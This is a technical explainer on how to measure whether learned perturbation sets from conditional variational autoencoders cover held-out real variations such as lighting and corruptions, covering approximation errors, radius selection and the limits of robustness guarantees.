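# Measuring how well learned perturbation sets cover held-out real variations

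## Learned perturbation sets and what it means for them to cover a variation

A learned perturbation set is a collection of altered versions of an input, such as one photograph under many kinds of light, that a neural network has learned to produce from examples. Researchers use these sets to specify which changes a classifier should ignore. They train the classifier to give every member of the set the same label as the original, and sometimes they also prove that it does. Such a proof is useful in practice only if the set contains the variations that weather, lighting and people produce. Coverage is the share of real variations, kept out of the network's training, that the set reproduces closely enough.

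Image and language models change their answers when their input changes in ways a person would ignore. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about video, adding fog to driving footage lowered the accuracy of 23 open models by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Rewording a question can have a similar effect. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark problems without changing the correct answers. One problem gives the thickness of four books on a shelf and asks for the total, 188 mm. Microsoft's language model Phi-4 answered correctly when the problem was in its original wording or phrased as a polite request, but replied that it lacked information when the question was split into several smaller ones. On 500 such school problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording and 38.2% when it also had to get every rewording right.

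Average accuracy can hide this because some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions made no detectable difference to accuracy but changed the answers to 8–23% of the items.

These are tests on samples. Thakur and colleagues had about 20 rewordings per problem, and a twenty-first might have broken an answer that survived the rest. A robustness guarantee is a stronger thing. Take an input x with correct label y, and let the perturbation set S(x) be the set of altered versions of x that count as equivalent to it. The guarantee is then the statement

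for every x′ in S(x), the classifier gives x′ the label y.

A verifier is a program that analyzes whole regions of inputs at once. Someone must first specify S(x), and the verifier then tries to prove the statement or find a counterexample.

### Sets from formulas and sets from pairs

For some variations, a formula defines S(x). The usual one is the norm ball, the set of all x + η where the change η has length at most r. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical case, a benchmark on small colour photographs in which all pixel values may change at once, each by up to 1/255. A norm ball contains the changes it stands for by definition, so nobody needs to measure whether it covers them.

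Simulated weather can also be described by a formula. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes each edit as a function P(x, k) of the image x and a few parameters k, which for fog include density and frequency. The simulated fog lowered one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 68.4% to 66.0%. Real fog on a road does not come with such parameters. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about snow on a street sign. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) makes it about an aircraft that steers by camera, since specifying its possible inputs would require defining every array of pixels that looks like a runway.

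Locus Lab, Kolter's research group at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in its plain-language account of this work that a small norm ball leaves out the variations one cares about, while a ball large enough to include them also includes an unreasonable number of other changes. For example, a pixel bound loose enough for fog that lightens a dark road by a third of the brightness scale also allows every other pattern of changes of that size, including ones that redraw the number on a speed sign.

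Often, one can instead collect pairs, each consisting of an input x and a real variation x̃ of it. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) used a collection of a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings, and a second collection in which every small photograph has 12 corrupted copies, with fog, snow, frost, blur and so on. (Software made the corrupted copies, so they are "real" only in the sense that they did not come from the learned set.) From the pairs they trained a generator g(z, x), a network that turns x and a latent vector z into an altered version of x. The latent vector is a list of numbers whose effects are determined by training. After training, a given z specifies a change such as dim light from the left. Letting z range over a bounded region gives a set of images with an exact mathematical definition, without anyone having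 to define variations such as fog by hand.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

Wong and Kolter's generator g is the decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of three networks trained together. The encoder takes x and x̃ and outputs a normal distribution over latent vectors, with mean μ(x, x̃) and scale σ(x, x̃), from which x̃ should be recoverable. The prior network takes only x and outputs another normal distribution over latent vectors, with mean μ(x) and scale σ(x). The decoder takes x and a latent vector and outputs an image.

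A training step runs a pair through the encoder, draws a z from the resulting distribution, decodes it and compares the outcome with x̃. There is an obvious way to cheat. Since x̃ is among the encoder's inputs, z could simply carry a compressed copy of x̃, and good reconstructions would then prove very little about what can be made from x. The training objective penalises this. Training maximises the right-hand side of

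log p(x̃ | x) ≥ E[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] − KL( q(z | x, x̃) ‖ p(z | x) ),

where q is the encoder's distribution, p(z | x) is the prior network's, and the average E runs over z drawn from q. The reconstruction term E[…] equals, up to a constant, minus half the squared distance between the decoded image and x̃. The KL term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as the encoder's mean moves away from the prior's centre, counted in units of the prior's scale. In words: rebuild x̃ well, from a latent vector that would have been unsurprising to someone who had only x.

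The penalty's weight is a design choice. For the corrupted photographs, Wong and Kolter raised it gradually from 0 to only 0.01, so the encoder can place variations far from the centre with little penalty.

Once training is over, the perturbation set needs only the prior network and the decoder:

S(x) = { g(μ(x) + u·σ(x), x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε }.

The latent ball for an input x is the set of latent vectors z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, where u is any vector of length at most ε and σ(x) scales each coordinate separately. The decoder then maps each z to a perturbed input. The ball is the same for every input in terms of u, but not in terms of z, because the prior network sets μ(x) and σ(x) for each input. Wu and colleagues conclude that radii cannot be compared across inputs or across models. For example, a radius of 2 may allow a wide range of lighting for one photograph and a narrow range for another. Wong and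 Kolter set ε from the encoder's output on pairs held out for this purpose.

They also prove that if both terms of the CVAE's objective are good enough for a given pair, then some latent vector within a computable radius decodes to within a computable distance of x̃. This condition has to hold for each pair separately. Training tends to improve the terms for pairs in the training data, but they may be poor for a new scene under a new lamp. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect coverage, but one still has to measure it.

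### Coverage of one pair and of many

Take a held-out pair (x, x̃), a distance d between images, and a tolerance δ. The set S(x) covers the pair if it has some member x′ with

d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ.

Wong and Kolter call this the "necessary subset" property. (Their definition uses a strict inequality and Locus Lab's account uses the one above, but the difference doesn't matter.) The tolerance is needed because a network that outputs continuous pixel values will almost never reproduce a photograph exactly. Finding the best x′ requires a search through the latent ball, which may fail to find it.

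Over n held-out pairs, coverage is the proportion for which this works:

coverage(ε, δ) = (1/n) · #{ i : min over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of d( g(μ(xᵢ) + u·σ(xᵢ), xᵢ), x̃ᵢ ) ≤ δ }.

Increasing the radius or the tolerance can raise coverage but never lower it, so a coverage figure is nearly impossible to interpret without both values.

The literature mostly reports something slightly different from this proportion. Wong and Kolter give the average of the smallest distances found, which can be low even if a few pairs are far apart. Katz and colleagues come closer. They compute the distance from each real runway image to the closest image their generator can make, and plot the cumulative distribution of those distances, which they call recall. The height of that curve at δ is a coverage figure. However, they computed it on the generator's own training images, so it probably overstates coverage of held-out images.

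### An example with brightness

Suppose the latent vector is a single number z and the generator adds z to every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Assume the photographs are grey enough that no pixel leaves this range. For one street photograph, the prior network gives μ(x) = 0 and σ(x) = 0.1. With radius ε = 2, the latent ball is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Let d be the root-mean-square pixel difference between two images, and let the tolerance be 0.02.

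Suppose we hold out three variations of the street. In the first, the sun has come out a little and every pixel is brighter by 0.15. The generator reproduces this exactly with z = 0.15, which corresponds to u = 1.5. That is inside the ball, so the pair is covered.

In another pair, strong sunlight makes every pixel brighter by 0.35. The generator could produce this image only with u = 3.5, which is outside the ball. The closest it can get within the ball is z = 0.2, which leaves a distance of 0.15, so the pair is not covered.

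In the last one, a building's shadow has darkened the left half of the picture by 0.3 and has not changed the right half. No value of z produces this change. The closest is z = −0.15, which makes the picture too light on the left and too dark on the right, also at a distance of 0.15.

Coverage is one in three. The two failures have the same error but different causes. Raising the radius to 3.5 would cover the strong sunlight, but no radius would cover the shadow, because the generator never learned that kind of change. Relaxing the tolerance to 0.15 would raise coverage to 100%, even though the generator still would not have learned shadows.

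The prior network alone can also make the set miss a variation. If it had given σ(x) = 0.05 for this street, the interval would have shrunk to ±0.1 and excluded even the mild sunshine, though the nominal radius would still have been 2.

### What coverage is easily taken for

One candidate measure of coverage is likelihood. Wong and Kolter define a companion property, "sufficient likelihood", which holds if latent vectors drawn at random from the ball give the real variation a high enough probability on average. This property is useful for generating extra training data, but coverage requires only that one suitable point exists in the ball. In the brightness example, a variation at u = 1.9 is fully covered even though random draws seldom land near it. That is enough for a worst-case guarantee, because the proof applies to every point in the ball, however rarely it is drawn. However, coverage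 alone is too lenient, since a set containing every possible image covers every variation.

Realistic samples don't establish coverage either. A generator that turned every street into the same realistic picture of light mist would produce convincing samples but cover almost nothing. One of the runway generators that Katz and colleagues trained showed signs of mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few kinds of image. When they compared its output with real images, even the closest matches were not very close. A test of coverage therefore has to start from a real x̃ and check whether the generator can match it, rather than start from the generator's samples.

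Classifier accuracy is perhaps the easiest measure to confuse with coverage, since papers report the two side by side. Wong and Kolter trained a classifier against their set of corruptions and then attacked it with the worst members they could find. It kept 55.6% accuracy at radius 10.2, 66.1% at radius 3.9 and 72.1% at radius 2.7. Accuracy rises as the set shrinks because the attack has fewer alterations to choose from, but coverage falls. At radius zero the attack has only one image per input, so accuracy there is almost no evidence that the classifier can handle fog.

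### What follows from a guarantee, and for which images

A guarantee over S(x) implies nothing about a variation outside S(x). The proof is valid whether or not the classifier gets the fierce sun right. Katz and colleagues explicitly limit their proof that the controller keeps an aircraft on the runway to the images their generator can produce. Even a guarantee about those images depends on how much of the latent space the proof covers. A benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses the same runway generator with its two latent variables ranging from −0.8 to 0.8, whereas Katz and colleagues trained it on values from −1 to 1. A guarantee proved on that benchmark does not cover runway images that the generator can produce only from latent values outside the narrower range.

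Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only as good as the generative model behind them. As a partial remedy, they suggest inspecting the counterexample when verification fails to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This can catch images that the generator wrongly includes in the set, but not those it wrongly leaves out. If the generator has never learned thick fog, the verifier has less to check, the proof gets easier, and no counterexample shows that fog is missing. Finding such a gap requires pairs from outside the generator.

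The tolerance leaves a smaller gap, because a covered variation is within δ of a member of S(x) but may not be a member itself, and a classifier can in principle change its answer across that distance. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, close this gap for controllers that land aircraft and follow lanes. They assume that every real image is within a fixed distance of some generated one, then verify over the generated images widened by that distance. If the assumption holds, safety on the widened set implies safety on real images. That assumption amounts to full coverage, which a score of 100% on a finite sample of pairs would support but not prove. Widening the set also makes safety harder to prove. Ladner and colleagues, writing about rounding errors, warn that relaxing a specification by a tolerance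 can create a counterexample where the original problem had none.

When the sets cover only some of the held-out variations, one can still bound how many the guarantee applies to. Suppose a verifier certifies the widened sets of 90 out of 100 test inputs, each with one held-out variation, and the sets cover 80 of the 100 variations to within δ. The guarantee then applies to between 70 and 80 of the variations, depending on how many of the uncovered variations belong to uncertified inputs.

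## Measuring how closely the latent ball reproduces a held-out image

Whether a learned set covers a held-out pair (x, x̃) depends on the smallest distance between x̃ and any image generated from the latent ball. When the generator is a neural network, nobody can compute this minimum exactly in practice, because the distance can rise and fall many times across the ball. Wong and Kolter estimate it with two upper bounds. They also report how well the autoencoder reconstructs x̃ when the latent vector can lie outside the ball, a number that is easy to mistake for evidence of coverage.

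### Three errors for one pair

For an image of m values (a colour photograph has three per pixel), let

D(z) = (1/m) · ‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖²

be the mean squared difference between the real variation and the image that the generator makes from z.

The encoder approximation error is the cheapest estimate. One takes the encoder's mean μ(x, x̃), measures its offset from the prior's centre in units of the prior's scale, pulls the result back to the ball if it lies outside, and decodes it:

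encoder approximation error = D(μ(x) + u₀·σ(x)), where u₀ = Proj_ε[ (μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x) ].

Proj_ε leaves a vector alone if its length is at most ε, and otherwise shortens it to length ε.

The searched approximation error starts from u₀ and looks for something better by projected gradient descent. Each step moves u in the direction that reduces the error fastest, with a step size of ε/20, and pulls u back if it has left the ball. After 50 steps, the error at the final u is an estimate of

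min over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of D(μ(x) + u·σ(x)).

Fifty full steps total 2.5ε and the ball is 2ε across, so the search has enough steps to cross it.

The reconstruction error ignores the ball. It uses one random draw from the encoder's distribution:

reconstruction error = D(μ(x, x̃) + v·σ(x, x̃)), where v is a draw from a standard normal distribution.

Both approximation errors belong to points inside the ball, so neither can be lower than the true minimum. If the search also keeps the best point it has visited, then

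true minimum ≤ searched error ≤ encoder error.

The reconstruction error has no fixed place in this ordering because its latent vector may lie outside the ball. In that case, a low error shows that the decoder can produce x̃, but not that the set contains it. In the earlier brightness example, the strong sunlight needed u = 3.5, but the radius was 2. If the encoder output 3.5, the reconstruction error would be near zero even though the set does not contain that variation.

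### Results for digits, corrupted photographs and lighting

Wong and Kolter measured all three errors on three kinds of held-out pairs. The simplest are handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, which software rotated by up to 45 degrees, rescaled and placed at random in a larger frame. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, supplied 10,000 test images with 12 corrupted copies each. The lighting test used 30 scenes that were not in the training data. The averages were:

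| Held-out variations | Encoder approximation error | Searched approximation error | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated, moved and skewed | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, corrupted | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.00057 |
| Scenes under other lighting | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

For digits and lighting, the search removed more than 60% of the encoder's error. Skipping the search can be misleading. When Wong and Kolter adapted the lighting model to photographs with 16 times as many pixels, the encoder error tripled to 0.060, which looks like a much worse perturbation set. But the error after the search rose only from 0.006 to 0.009, so most of the deterioration came from the encoder proposing worse latent points rather than from the ball containing worse matches.

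### Two results that look wrong

Although the search started from the encoder's proposal, it ended with a slightly higher error than the proposal on the corrupted photographs (0.006 against 0.005). Also surprisingly, a random draw from the encoder gives a lower error than the encoder's mean on all three datasets, by a factor of about nine for the photographs. Neither the paper nor the guide to Wong and Kolter's released code explains these results, so the explanations below are inferences from their other numbers.

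Overshooting could explain why the search failed. The radius for the photographs was 28, so the step size was 1.4, while half of the encoder's proposals lay within 3.9 of the centre. If each step has that full length, as in the attack code that Locus Lab published, a search that starts near a good point will jump past it and circle around it. Returning the last point instead of the best one would then give a slightly worse result. Wong and Kolter trained two other generators on the same corruptions, using less tidy pairs. Both generators had a much higher encoder error, 0.019, which the search reduced to 0.010 and 0.007.

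It could also be a clerical error. A shorter table lists a single approximation error per dataset (0.11, 0.005 and 0.006). For digits and lighting these are the searched values, so 0.005 may be the searched value for the photographs too, and the longer table may have the two figures swapped. The lighting table almost certainly has two headings swapped, since it lists an average error over the ball that exceeds the maximum. Either way, 0.005 is a valid upper bound and the conclusion about coverage hardly changes.

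The error at the encoder's mean is harder to explain. Projection did not cause it on the photographs, because the longest proposal on the test set had length 26.6 and was already inside the ball. If the decoder were linear, the mean would have to do better than the average draw, since random scatter could only add error. But real decoders are nonlinear, and training decodes only draws. In a space of several hundred dimensions, nearly all draws land in a thin shell some distance from the mean, so the decoder can be accurate in the shell without being accurate at its centre. That might account for a factor of nine, though a difference in how the evaluation code computes the two numbers would also explain it.

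It matters whether those better draws lie inside the ball, because if they do, the ball covers the variations more closely than the search found. The published KL terms allow a rough check. For a latent space of k dimensions, the average squared length of a draw, in the prior's units, is

2·KL + k + Σ ln( σ(x, x̃)² / σ(x)² ).

The last term is negative if the encoder's distribution is narrower than the prior's, as one would expect when x̃ is among the encoder's inputs. Dropping the term then gives an upper limit on the typical length of a draw. For the digits, KL is 22.2 and k is 128, so the limit is 13.1, and the radius was 14. For the photographs, KL is 69.3 and k is 512, so the limit is 25.5, and the radius was 28. Typical draws therefore seem to be inside the ball in both cases, and the true minimum is probably closer to the reconstruction error than to the error found by search. For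 lighting, the limit is 19.7 and the radius 17, so the calculation doesn't show whether typical draws are inside the ball. A better test would start several searches from encoder draws, pull each one into the ball, and keep the best point found.

### A failed search does not prove absence

If the search finds a point within the tolerance, the set covers the pair, and anyone can confirm this by decoding the point. If it finds none, the set may lack the variation or the search may have missed it. The search can get stuck on the digits, for example, because when two thin strokes don't overlap, moving one slightly closer to the other barely changes the squared error, so the gradient is little help in finding a better point.

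Stopping early is another way to miss a match. Locus Lab's worked example uses a single CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog and its 12 corrupted copies. The search there started from random latent vectors rather than from the encoder's proposals. The average error fell from 0.0165 to 0.0038 in the first ten steps and to 0.0017 by the end of 50, and it was still falling by about 7% over the last nine. (The generator had trained on these same 12 copies, so the example demonstrates the search and not coverage of held-out pairs.)

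Proving that no latent vector in the ball decodes to a close match for the held-out image would require a lower bound on D over the whole ball. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, developed a method that could in principle supply one. For a variational autoencoder of digits, they tried to prove that every latent vector in a small box around the encoder's mean decodes to within a fixed distance of the original digit. Their method replaces the network's equations with looser ones that a computer can optimise over, which gives an upper bound on any quadratic function of the outputs. Because −D is quadratic, the method can bound it from above, which bounds D from below. The method also accepts ball-shaped regions.

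They did not use it this way, and the sizes are discouraging. The proof succeeded for half the digits when the box extended about 0.5 times the encoder's scale in each direction, whereas Wong and Kolter's ball for digits extends 14 times the prior's scale. The decoder had only about 10,000 activations, and in the experiments on classifiers the bounds loosened as networks grew. For now, a coverage test on a realistic generator can confirm matches but can't rule them out, so its coverage figure is a lower bound.

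### What counts as a small error

An error of 0.005 is hard to interpret without the scale of the pixel values, which Wong and Kolter do not give. Image software commonly represents brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 (raw units), but training code often standardises these values by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.2, standardising multiplies every squared error by 25.

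One of their simpler experiments suggests that the digits, at least, were standardised. They trained generators to add noise to MNIST digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. In raw units, the squared difference between x and x̃ is then at most 0.3² = 0.09 per pixel, so a generator that returned the original digit unchanged would have an error of 0.09 or less. The searched errors for two network designs were 0.25 and 0.27, and the encoder errors were 0.31 and 0.30. If these were in raw units, the learned sets would be about three times worse than using the original digit.

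Standardisation fits these numbers well. Noise spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 has a mean square of 0.03, and the standard deviation of MNIST's pixels is about 0.308, so returning the original digit would give an error of about 0.03/0.308² = 0.32 in standardised units. The searched errors of 0.25 and 0.27 are only 15–20% lower than that. Wong and Kolter do mention the inherent difficulty of this setting, but readers need the unaltered image's error to see how little the generators achieved.

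A blank frame gives a crude baseline for the rotated digits. Based on MNIST's published mean and standard deviation, it would score about 0.05 in raw units, or 0.52 after standardisation. If the searched error of 0.11 is in raw units, it is worse than the blank frame's, which is hard to believe when the same generator scores 0.04 on random draws from the encoder. If it is in standardised units, the search removes about four-fifths of the blank frame's error, which seems much more plausible.

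Dathathri and colleagues chose the median squared distance between a digit and the nearest digit with a different label as their yardstick, which relates more directly to classification. This median is 40.97 in total, or about 0.052 per pixel. If Wong and Kolter's digits are standardised, their searched error corresponds to a squared distance of about 18, less than half the median. If the units are raw, it corresponds to 194, and a typical match would be much further from its target than the nearest digit with a different label typically is.

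For the photographs and the lighting, there is no published distance from x to x̃ without a generator. This is the most important missing number. Suppose JPEG compression changes a small photograph so little that the original already scores 0.004. An error of 0.005 would then be a failure. If frost moves the original to 0.1, the same 0.005 would mean that the generator had reproduced 95% of the change. A useful way to report the result would be the ratio

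searched error / mean squared difference between x and x̃,

calculated for each kind of corruption. A ratio near 1 means the generator adds nothing to the original image. The nearest thing to a baseline in the paper is the average error of random members of the set, 0.029 for the photographs. The search found points with about a fifth of that error, so the set isn't just a cloud of near-identical images. But this doesn't show that the original image would have done any worse.

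### From the nearest generated image to the real one

Small errors per value can add up to a long distance. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. If the units are raw, an average squared error of 0.005 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of

√(0.005 × 3,072) ≈ 3.9

between the real corrupted photograph and the nearest generated one that the search or the encoder found. (This is unrelated to the latent radius of 3.9 that Wong and Kolter used in testing classifiers. The two are distances in different spaces.)

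To extend a guarantee from the generated image to the real one, somebody must prove that the classifier's answer stays the same across this distance, and 3.9 is a long way by the standards of such proofs. The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, the vote cannot change within a radius of

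R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Current work on CIFAR-10 mostly compares radii of around 1 or less. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) varies the amount of noise from image to image and reports particularly large gains at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reached the best certified accuracy of its time at radii 0.75 and 1.00, with improvements of 2.7% and 3.8%.

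The formula shows why a radius of 3.9 can't be certified for ordinary photographs. With σ = 1, the winning class would need a probability of 0.99995. Using a finite sample limits the radius further. With the settings Wong and Kolter used for certification, 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2σ. Reaching 3.9 therefore takes noise with a standard deviation of 1.22, which is more than the entire range from black to white and hides most of the image.

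Existing proofs could cover the gap for some photographs if the errors are in standardised units, but the units are unstated. Wong and Kolter loosely based their code on the structure of robustness, a software library whose documentation gives standard deviations of about 0.20 for CIFAR-10's three colours. With those deviations, 0.005 in standardised units converts to 0.0002 per value in raw units and a distance of about 0.8, which is within the range where smoothing works for some photographs.

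Distances grow with image size even if the error per value does not. The lighting photographs at the lowest resolution have about 70,000 values, so a searched error of 0.006 corresponds to a distance of about 20 in raw units. At the highest resolution, an error of 0.009 corresponds to a distance of about 100.

A classifier proven correct on every generated image can still mislabel a real image that the generator doesn't reproduce exactly. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w has length 0.5, and gives the correct label when the score is positive. Suppose also that every generated image provably scores at least 1, and that the real image is 3.9 away from the nearest one. If the difference points directly against w, the real image can score as low as 1 − 0.5 × 3.9 = −0.95 and get the wrong label.

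That is the worst case. A difference in a random direction among 3,072 dimensions would typically change the score by only about 0.035. The effect of the detail a decoder leaves out of a photograph is probably somewhere in between, because no attacker chose that detail but it isn't random either. It might be the fine structure of frost, which could well matter to a classifier. One can check by running the classifier on both images of every held-out pair and counting the disagreements. Wong and Kolter do something close to this by testing their smoothed classifiers on the actual corrupted photographs, where the best one got 92.6% right. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but it is only a test on samples, and a perturbation set was meant to provide more than that.

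### Averages and the pairs that fail

All the errors above are means over a test set. A mean of 0.005 could come from 12 kinds of corruption that each score 0.005, or from 11 that score 0.001 and one that scores 0.049. With a tolerance of 0.01, in the same squared units, coverage is 100% in the first case and 92% in the second, where the set misses one kind of corruption entirely. Someone who wants a guarantee about fog needs to know whether fog is the kind it misses. Wong and Kolter's table for digits includes standard deviations, but these describe how much the mean changed between five passes over the test set with fresh random variations, not the spread between pairs.

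The average error limits how many pairs can fail. Errors cannot be negative, so if they average 0.005, at most half of the pairs can have an error above 0.01. By this reasoning, known as Markov's inequality, the published average for the corrupted photographs implies coverage of at least 50% at a tolerance of 0.01 and at least 90% at 0.05. The actual coverage may be far higher. Wong and Kolter's search computes an error for each of the 120,000 test pairs before averaging, so counting how many errors fall below a given tolerance would take almost no extra work.

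## Estimating the radius from the encoder

How closely the latent ball reproduces a held-out image depends on its radius ε, which training does not set. Wong and Kolter choose ε after training. They take pairs kept out of training, use the encoder to map each real variation to a point in the latent space, and make the ball just large enough to contain all of these points.

### The maximum-length rule

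For each validation pair, one subtracts the prior's centre μ(x) from the encoder's mean μ(x, x̃), divides each coordinate by the prior's scale σ(x) for that coordinate, and takes the length of the result. This is the encoding length:

ℓ(x, x̃) = ‖ (μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x) ‖.

The radius is the largest encoding length in the validation set:

ε = max over i of ℓ(xᵢ, x̃ᵢ).

Here is the calculation for three invented pairs in a latent space with two dimensions:

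| Pair | Prior's centre | Prior's scale | Encoder's mean | Standardised offset | Encoding length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, mild sun | (1, 0) | (0.5, 2) | (1.6, 1.6) | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.4 |
| Street, fog | (1, 0) | (0.5, 2) | (2.5, 8) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Harbour, fog | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | (2, 2) | 2.8 |

Before standardising, the foggy harbour is further from its prior's centre than the foggy street (10 against 8.1). But the harbour's prior is much wider, so the harbour has a shorter encoding length. The foggy street alone sets the radius at 5, and without that pair the radius would be 2.8.

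The rule ensures that the ball contains the encoder's proposal for every validation pair, so the best match in the ball is at least as good as the decoded proposal. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that the ball will also contain other images, some unwanted. They still prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, which would understate what the classifier has to withstand.

This preference makes sense for proofs, because a counterexample can reveal an image that the set wrongly includes but not one that it leaves out. It is less clearly right when the goal is only to test a classifier by attacking it, because an attacker who can use unrealistic images will make the classifier look worse than it is in real fog.

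Locus Lab demonstrates the rule on its photograph of a frog. The longest of the 12 encodings has length 10.58, so Locus Lab rounds up and sets the radius to 11. In general, it recommends using held-out pairs rather than training copies like these, so that the radius doesn't overfit the training set. Training shortens the encodings of the pairs it uses, so a radius based on them could easily be too small for new pairs.

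### The radii and what they depend on

The rule gave a radius of 14 for the transformed digits, 28 for the corrupted photographs and 17 for lighting at the lowest resolution. The validation sets contained 1,000 digits, 1,000 photographs with 12 corrupted copies of each, and 25 scenes. For the digits, the radius was 14 whether the generator trained on one fixed variation per digit, on five, or on new random variations throughout training.

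These radii depend on how strongly training penalises long encodings, as well as on how much the images vary. Wong and Kolter measured the radius for the lighting photographs at three resolutions, with the same lighting conditions in each. It rose from 17 to 25 when they doubled the height and width, then fell to 21 when they doubled them again. In that last step they also raised the weight on the KL penalty from 1 to 10 to keep the samples looking reasonable, and a heavier penalty pulls encodings towards the centre.

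### Clean originals or random pairs

The corrupted photographs come with clean originals, so Wong and Kolter could choose what to pair with what. One generator always received the clean photograph as x and a corrupted copy as x̃. Another trained on random pairs drawn from the original and its corrupted copies, and another on random pairs of corrupted copies only. The results on the test set were:

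| Training pairs | Radius | Median encoding length | Longest encoding | Encoder error | Searched error | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original → corrupted copy | 28 | 3.85 | 26.6 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 69.3 |
| Random, originals included | 34 | 10.95 | 31.3 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 160.6 |
| Random, corrupted copies only | 28 | 10.82 | 29.6 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 182.9 |

(The caption of the original table attributes the lengths to the validation set, but the paper's text attributes the maximum to the test set. Only the test set fits the radii, since a longest validation encoding of 29.6 would have required a radius of at least 29.6.)

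Wong and Kolter think the radius of 34 is larger because that generator has to produce originals as well as corrupted copies. That can't explain why encodings are also long when the pairs contain no originals. A likelier reason is that the generator has to undo one corruption before applying another. It has to learn 12 kinds of change when it starts from a clean photograph, but 132 when it converts between corrupted copies, such as from fog to pixelation. The latent vector may also have to supply detail that the corruption removed from x.

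The radius shows little of this difference. It is 28 both for clean originals and for corrupted copies only, although the median encoding is almost three times as long in the second case. Latent units differ between models, so the lengths are only loosely comparable, but the KL term and the encoder error are also better for clean originals.

With corrupted copies only, the longest test encoding is 29.6 and the radius is 28, so at least one test encoding lies outside the ball. The rule guarantees only that the ball contains the validation encodings. The test set has ten times as many photographs as the validation set, so an occasional longer encoding is unsurprising.

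Wong and Kolter recommend using the clean image as x whenever it is known, as it usually is in a test. But a car driving through fog has only the foggy image, and a generator trained only on clean inputs may not produce a sensible set around it. The lighting photographs have no clean version, so the generator for them was trained on random pairs of lighting conditions.

### Theorem 1, premise by premise

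The maximum-length rule is empirical, whereas Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1, mentioned earlier, gives a radius based on the training objective. The theorem applies to a single pair (x, x̃) and has two premises.

One premise is that the reconstruction term for this pair is at least some number R:

E[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] ≥ R.

The decoder's distribution is normal with unit variance, so this is equivalent to a bound on the average squared error over the encoder's draws:

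E‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² ≤ −2R − m·log(2π),

where m is the number of values in the image.

The other premise is that the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior's is at most Kᵢ/2 in each latent dimension i.

Next, pick a share 1 − α of probability, such as one half. Let r be the radius within which a standard normal distribution, with as many dimensions as the latent space, has that share of its probability. Then there is a latent vector z with

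‖ (z − μ(x)) / σ(x) ‖ ≤ Br + √(ΣKᵢ)

and

‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ (−2R − m·log(2π)) / (1 − α).

B is a limit on how much wider the encoder's distribution can be than the prior's in any one dimension, given the Kᵢ.

The proof uses the region within r of the encoder's mean, measured in units of the encoder's scale, which contains a share 1 − α of the encoder's draws. If every point in this region had an error greater than the average error divided by 1 − α, the region's contribution alone would exceed the average, which is impossible. So at least one point in the region has an error no greater than the average divided by 1 − α.

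It remains to find how far that point can be from the prior's centre. In one dimension, the KL divergence is

½ · (s − 1 − ln s + d²),

where d is the offset between the two means in units of the prior's scale and s is the ratio of the encoder's variance to the prior's. Since s − 1 − ln s is never negative, d² is at most Kᵢ. Summing over dimensions, the encoding length is at most √(ΣKᵢ). The same expression limits s, and B is the square root of the largest s that the premises allow. The point is therefore at most Br from the encoder's mean in the prior's units, and the triangle inequality gives the total.

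(The full statement in the paper's appendix leaves out the factor ½ in the premise about the KL divergence. Without it, the bound on the encoding length would be too small by a factor of √2, so the version in the main text is the correct one.)

### Which pairs the theorem covers

Every pair meets the premises for some R and some Kᵢ, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting bounds are small enough to be useful for pairs outside the training data. In the earlier brightness example, the generator could not reproduce a building's shadow, and the closest image had a mean squared error of 0.15² = 0.0225. With α at one half, the error bound for that pair would be at least 0.045, so it would hold without ensuring a close match.

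The theorem also helps little in testing a new pair. Finding R and Kᵢ for the pair requires x̃, and anyone who has x̃ can decode some latent vectors and measure the error directly.

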